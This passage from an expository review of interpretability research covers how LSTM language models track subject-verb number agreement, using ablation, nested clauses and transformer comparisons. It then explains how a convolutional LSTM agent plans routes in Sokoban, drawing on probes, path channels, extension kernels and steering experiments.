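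In the original Italian network, removing the most important cell, number 815, lowered accuracy for plural subjects with a singular attractor from 94% to 75%. No single removal reduced any of the 20 networks to chance, so the information was less concentrated than in the English network. The researchers then removed cells cumulatively, in order of their individual effects. Average accuracy for plural subjects fell to 50% after two removals and to about 10% after more. They infer that the networks predict a singular verb by default and use these cells mainly to override that default.

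The networks' score fell from 94% to 50% when they lost two cells, and then fell further to 10%. The further fall means that they still had information about the plural after losing the two cells. The paper's estimate that fewer than 0.2% of the cells carry the plural is based on the 50% figure, so it is too low.

In 19 of the 20 networks, the top cell's gates opened and closed much as they did in the English network. In seven of these, the cell was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, or the reverse, so one cell handled both singular and plural. Gender agreement also relied on few cells. After three were removed, average accuracy with an attractor was 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones.

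A network trained on a different task gave a similar result. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports that in each of ten training runs, only 2 to 4 units had a large effect when removed. Removing the most important one always caused errors that depended on word length.

### Two subjects at once

The researchers also used the mechanism to predict how the network would handle sentences they had not yet tested. If very few cells can carry a number past an attractor, the network should have trouble carrying two at once. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the cells are already holding the number of "boy" when "farmer" arrives. The network should therefore fail on "watches" but succeed on "knows", although "knows" is much further from its subject.

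The Italian network did fail in this way. When the two subjects differed in number, it did worse than chance on the inner verb because it usually gave that verb the outer subject's number. It did better than chance on the outer verb. It also did so on the inner verb when nothing separated that verb from its subject, presumably because the short-range cells could help. When one clause followed the other instead of sitting inside it, the network made almost no errors.

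The researchers gave the same kinds of sentence to 61 Italian students, who read them one word at a time and reported mistakes. Like the network, the students had more trouble with the inner verb than with the outer one when the subjects differed in number. But they did slightly better than chance on the hardest inner verbs (p = 0.028), and the effect of differing subjects was not significantly larger when the inner subject was farther from its verb.

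The comparison is rough because the network predicted a verb, whereas the students had to notice a wrong one. A student who tended to answer "correct" when unsure would have missed more mistakes and seemed worse at agreement.

A successful prediction is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards, but other mechanisms could also explain this one's success. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021) tested four transformers, which have no LSTM cells, in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. The transformers were nearly perfect when the inner subject was next to its verb, but below chance when three words came between them. Failure on such sentences therefore does not by itself show that a model has too few number cells.

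A network with few cells can still track more than one grammatical number. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained six kinds of recurrent network on an artificial language with many nested sentences. In one LSTM, a single cell carried the numbers of several nouns at once, and just before each verb its value showed whether the relevant noun was singular or plural. All six kinds handled longer distances than those in their training data, but none reliably handled deeper nesting. The limit of the Italian networks may therefore reflect how rarely Wikipedia text requires tracking two numbers at once, rather than how much a cell can hold.

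### The same task in transformers

Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and xLSTM seem to have no published counterpart to this work, but researchers have traced agreement in transformers. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) describes an attention head in a Gemma model that writes the subject's grammatical number along a single direction. A later neuron is positive for plural subjects, which favours plural verbs, and negative for singular subjects, which favours singular verbs. This resembles Italian cell 815, but the cell has to hold the number at every word between subject and verb, while the attention head copies it from an earlier position.

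In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed agreement through the training of Pythia transformers, including ten runs of one model. To test whether a group of neurons matters, they replaced its activity with its average, and separately with its activity on the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural. The second test checks whether the verb changes as predicted, which zero ablation (setting the activity to zero) alone cannot show.

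By the end of training, 18 neurons and one attention head were enough to capture the main channel for agreement in the largest of these models. They also worked for other sentence structures and for examples from Wikipedia. The model had learned agreement within the first 2% of training, when many more neurons were involved and two other heads carried the subject's number. Its accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 94.8% as the mechanism changed. Lakretz and colleagues examined their English LSTM only after training, so its number cells may not have been the ones that first learned the task.

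## A convolutional LSTM that plans in Sokoban

Tracing the weights between cells showed how one LSTM carries a subject's grammatical number to the verb, but not how it recognises the subject. Two studies from 2025 explained more of the computation in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. One decoded the routes along which the network was going to push boxes. The other described how the weights turn the picture of the board into such routes, and the routes into the next move.

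In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The standard levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8 by 8 playing area. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner without a target stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. The right first move can therefore depend on a push that comes dozens of moves later.

### A memory in the shape of the board

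The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It learns by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for each box on a target, a reward of 10 for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. It is "model-free", meaning its designers give it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure, so any ability to look ahead has to come from training.

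A convolutional LSTM has the same kinds of gate as an ordinary one, but its cells form grids that match the board. The input gate of the cell at square $s$ is

$$i_s = \sigma\Big(\sum_{r \in N(s)} \big(W_{r-s}\, x_r + U_{r-s}\, h_r\big) + b\Big),$$

where $N(s)$ is the 3 by 3 block of squares around $s$, $x_r$ is the layer's input at square $r$, and $h_r$ is its previous hidden state there. The weights depend on where $r$ lies relative to $s$, but not on $s$ itself, so the same cell sits at every square. A channel is one such cell with all its copies, and its values form a map of the board. A kernel is the small grid of weights from one channel to another.

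The main network in both studies has three layers of 32 channels. It runs all three layers three times (three "ticks") before each move. On a 10 by 10 board, including the border of walls, it has 9,600 cells, but a researcher only has to label 96 channels.

### Why standing still helps

The network solves more levels if researchers make the agent stand still for the first few steps. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, give these solve rates, in per cent, for new levels:

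| Difficulty | No thinking steps | Six thinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Medium | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| Hard | 42.8 | 49.7 |

The board doesn't change while the agent waits, so the gain comes from extra computation on the same information. This helps partly because information takes time to spread across the board. Each convolution carries it one square in each direction, and the network performs nine in sequence per move. Apart from what a pooled summary of the whole board provides, information about an obstacle may take several moves to reach distant squares.

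Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on levels with a corridor. One box and target are next to each other at the mouth of the corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target immediately earns a reward but blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors (2 squares) without any thinking steps, but needed three to solve at least half of those with the longest (14 squares).

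*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit of waiting appears within the first 70 million training steps. This benefit then grows on hard levels and shrinks on medium ones, probably because the network learns to solve more of the medium levels without waiting.

### Decoding arrows from single squares

Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in the cell states. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours, so they guessed that the network would store a plan square by square. They tested for two properties of each square:

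- Agent approach direction: the direction of the agent's next move onto the square.
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers recorded a trained agent's cell states and later moves as it played, then trained linear probes to predict these directions. The smallest probe reads only the 32 values at the relevant square and has 160 weights. A baseline probe reads the raw board instead.

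On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. The table therefore gives the average of the published F1 scores for the five answers.

| Source | Agent, one square | Agent, 3 by 3 block | Box, one square | Box, 3 by 3 block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
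| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The baseline gains far more than the other probes do from also reading the neighbouring squares, so most of the information about a square is stored at that square.

The raw-board baseline is easy to beat, however. A single square of the board contains no information about a target five squares away, whereas even an untrained stack of convolutions combines information from a wider area. Probes on an untrained DRC would be a fairer comparison. Bush and colleagues partly address this by probing the network throughout early training, where the scores rise substantially. But the probes predict the agent's own behaviour, so the early scores may be low because that behaviour is more erratic at first.

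They also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes with 10,240 weights, trained on a layer's whole cell state, predicted the action a given number of steps ahead only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The plan is evidently more like a map of arrows than a list.

### From decoded arrows to changed behaviour

When the agent stood still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, the decoded arrows became better at predicting its later behaviour over the 15 ticks. In individual levels, several chains of arrows grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Some chains first ran through a corridor the agent could not use, then switched to a longer route. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the arrows went around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in three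 of the five examples shown.

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result. Their evidence that the agent evaluates sequences is the weakest of the three, because it comes mostly from hand-made levels chosen for clarity. The arrows show that one route replaced another, but not which computation led the agent to reject the first.

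To test whether the network acts on the arrows, the researchers wrote new ones into its state. Each answer $k$ has a vector of probe weights $w_k$, and adding $w_k$ to the cell state at a square steers the network towards that answer there. In 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In another 200, it could push one box along a short or a long route. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route at every step, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level using the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent, with random vectors of similar length for comparison.

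| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors did surprisingly well in most cases, perhaps because any disturbance along the whole short option discourages the agent from taking it. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Bush and colleagues made 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking steps. Adding an arrow into the corridor, or one that moved the first box aside, let the agent solve levels it had failed before. The effect depended on the layer, and in layer 2 the box arrow worked no better than a random vector.

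### Labelling 96 channels

Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels can be read without a probe. Their network, from the 2024 study, had been trained for 2 billion steps. They inspected the hidden state of every channel by eye and labelled 75 of the 96.

To check the labels, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts each channel from the objects on the board and the future moves of the agent and boxes, and compared it with one that uses only the objects. Many channels are displaced from the board by a square or two, so they also searched for the best shift.

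| Group | Channels | What the channels mark | Correlation with future moves included | Correlation with objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Agent movement and next action | 18 | The agent's path, or its next move | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Combined paths | 29 | Paths in two or more directions | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets | 0.77 | 0.71 |
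| No label | 21 | Unknown | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The labels thus vary widely in quality. In the largest labelled group, a correlation of 0.48 means that the features account for 23% of the variance. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, since a channel may also hold a rejected or half-finished route. But the unlabelled channels have correlations not much lower than those of the combined paths, and they too correlate better with future moves than with the objects on the board, so some of them probably carry part of the plan.

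The box channels can also store two moves in different directions for the same square, which a single arrow per square can't. Suppose one box will cross a square to the right, and a second will later cross it downwards. Short-term channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels hold later ones. While the short-term "right" channel is active at that square, it keeps the input gate of the short-term "down" channel nearly shut. After the first push, this inhibition ends and the stored "down" move transfers from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

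### How the weights extend a path

Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the agent in the picture of the board start the route by activating a few squares beside these objects in the path channels. Other kernels then extend the path. In a "push right" channel, a forward kernel uses the value at one square to add to the value at the next square to the right, and a backward kernel does the same to the left.

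A simplified example with six squares in a row shows the advantage of using both. A box stands on square 1 and the target is just beyond square 6. At each update, each active square also activates its neighbours.

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | – | – | – | – | on |
| 1 | on | on | – | – | on | on |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | on | on |

The two ends meet after two updates, whereas forward extension from the box alone would take five.

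Turn kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "right" to "down". They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so a path normally continues straight until something stops it. At walls and targets, the picture of the board and the object channels contribute negative values. This is possible partly because this network's output gate uses tanh and can be negative, unlike the gate in a standard LSTM.

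The same kernels can also remove a path. If a path runs into a wall, they carry the negative value back along it, square by square, until an alternative at an earlier junction becomes stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 512 levels by making the negative value positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the path from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term channels. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as choosing between directions.

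### Choosing a path and making a move

When two short-term channels propose different directions at one square, their kernels make each suppress the other. If each channel gains half its own value and loses the other's value at every update, starting values of 1.0 and 0.9 become 0.60 and 0.35, then 0.55 and −0.08, so a small initial difference soon decides the direction. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers set the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero, and both routes stayed active. This result supports the mechanism, but it comes from only one specially built level.

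To turn the chosen route into a move, agent-movement channels copy the box path, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Four other channels pick out the direction at the agent's square, and another four spread the result over the whole grid for the output layer to use. After the move, the new board image cancels the part of the path the agent has just completed.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different action in 10,000 situations by changing each group of channels according to its label. The table includes a comparison with probes from earlier work.

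| What the researchers changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next action, whole grid | 99.7 |
| Next action, agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Box movement, with a probe | 82.5 |
| Agent movement, with a probe | 20.7 |

The first two scores mainly confirm the last stage before the output. The box channels are a better test of the plan, but they barely outperform the probe, and the margins of error overlap. Changing the channels directly clearly works better for agent movement. The score for agent movement is lower partly because the test includes moments when the agent is pushing a box and these channels don't affect the move.

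If the first complete route wins, the network should prefer short routes only because they usually connect sooner. This more surprising prediction also held. The researchers built a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares and started the network with two squares missing from each, and it took the longer route. It took the shorter route when three squares were missing from the longer one and two from the shorter one.

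Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from results like these that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. There is good evidence that the network searches through routes. It is less clear that its channels encode how good an outcome is, because their values do not reflect the penalty for extra steps. Rules that join boxes to targets and keep the first connection could produce much of the same behaviour, so whether the network counts as a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly one defines a goal.

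### How much of the play the named parts explain

Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much the network depends on its stored plan by clearing what chosen channels had carried over from earlier moves. They recomputed those channels from the previous board alone, so the network could still use anything it could work out in one step. This reduced the number of medium levels solved by:

- 57.6% for all 59 path channels (box, agent and combined);
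- 41.3% for a random 37 of these;
- 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

The important comparison is between equal groups of 37 channels, and it supports the division. But without any memory in its path channels, the network would still solve about a third of medium levels, presumably because it can rebuild short plans at every move. The experiment also provides little evidence about what the other 37 channels do within a move. Ablating one object channel, which marks boxes, targets and the agent, changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels.

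The paper also leaves out part of the LSTM. Replacing the cell state carried over from the previous move with its mean reduced the number of levels solved by 21%, while doing the same to the forget gate reduced it by only 3%. Replacing the hidden state or any other gate reduced it to zero. This network therefore carries its plan mainly in $h$. The additive memory that distinguishes an LSTM from simpler networks contributes much less, but enough that an account without it is incomplete.

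The clean pictures of extension kernels are averages over many kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues report seeing the ideal pattern in many of the individual kernels for pushing a box down, but not in most. They describe many of the exceptions as copies of the pattern that are shifted or have an extra square or two.

Paths on larger boards faded before their ends met, which gave a way to test the kernels. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve one type of level at up to 25 by 25 squares instead of 15 by 15, and another at 40 by 40. The main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the larger board, but an appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that setting. More importantly, the change that worked strengthened all the recurrent kernels. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels, as the explanation would suggest, did not work as well.

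Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. They can't explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another and back, or why moving an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes its route. Neither study reports the most direct test of completeness, which would be to build a network from only the labelled channels and idealised kernels and let it play. Comparing its solve rate with the agent's 76.6% on medium levels would show how much of the agent's performance the explanation accounts for.

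### The same parts in other networks

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for these parts in four more networks that differed only in their random initialisation. An automatic method found 28 to 36 box and agent channels in each, compared with 38 in the main network. All four had similar extension kernels, and most had the pattern of mutual suppression. The researchers did not repeat the ablations on these networks, so the results support a shared structure more strongly than a shared function.

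They also date the suppression mechanism to 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. Their measure is

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|},$$

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" the average weight between directions. It equals 1 whenever the first is positive and the second negative, however small they are. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 would score as high as 0.5 and −0.2. The date therefore tells us when the signs became right, while the weights themselves kept growing long afterwards.

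Bush and colleagues also decoded the same two properties from a DRC with one layer and nine ticks, from one with nine layers and a single tick, and from a 24-block network without recurrence. In the 24-block network, the box arrows became more accurate up to about the tenth block and the agent's arrows up to about the sixteenth. Such a plan does not require an LSTM, although these results don't establish that the other networks build it with the same kernels.

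Work from 2026 extends the findings and does not seem to dispute them. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) trained recurrent Sokoban networks without an LSTM's cell state. When compute was limited, the best of these had four layers and scored higher than the best non-recurrent network, which had eight. This is consistent with the cell state's minor role in Taufeeque and colleagues' network. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) turns the findings on planning into a list of criteria for AI agents that do research, including local probes, refinement over ticks and extension from both ends.

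### Why this network was readable

The researchers could check their labels against Sokoban's known rules, much as counting cells could be checked against the rules of artificial languages. The network's design helped even more. Its memory has the shape of the board, so a researcher can lay a channel over the level and see whether it follows a route. Every square uses the same weights, so a kernel has a direct meaning, such as "one square to the right". The boxes and targets are visible from the start, so a search has two obvious starting points.

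The DRC's hidden states were harder to interpret when Bush and colleagues trained one on Mini PacMan, where an agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The board is still a visible grid, but the ghosts move and the agent's immediate target keeps changing. Probes for the agent's approach direction, which had worked in Sokoban, decoded little. After some experimentation, the researchers could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 moves, but they suspect that this only correlates with whatever the network uses to plan.
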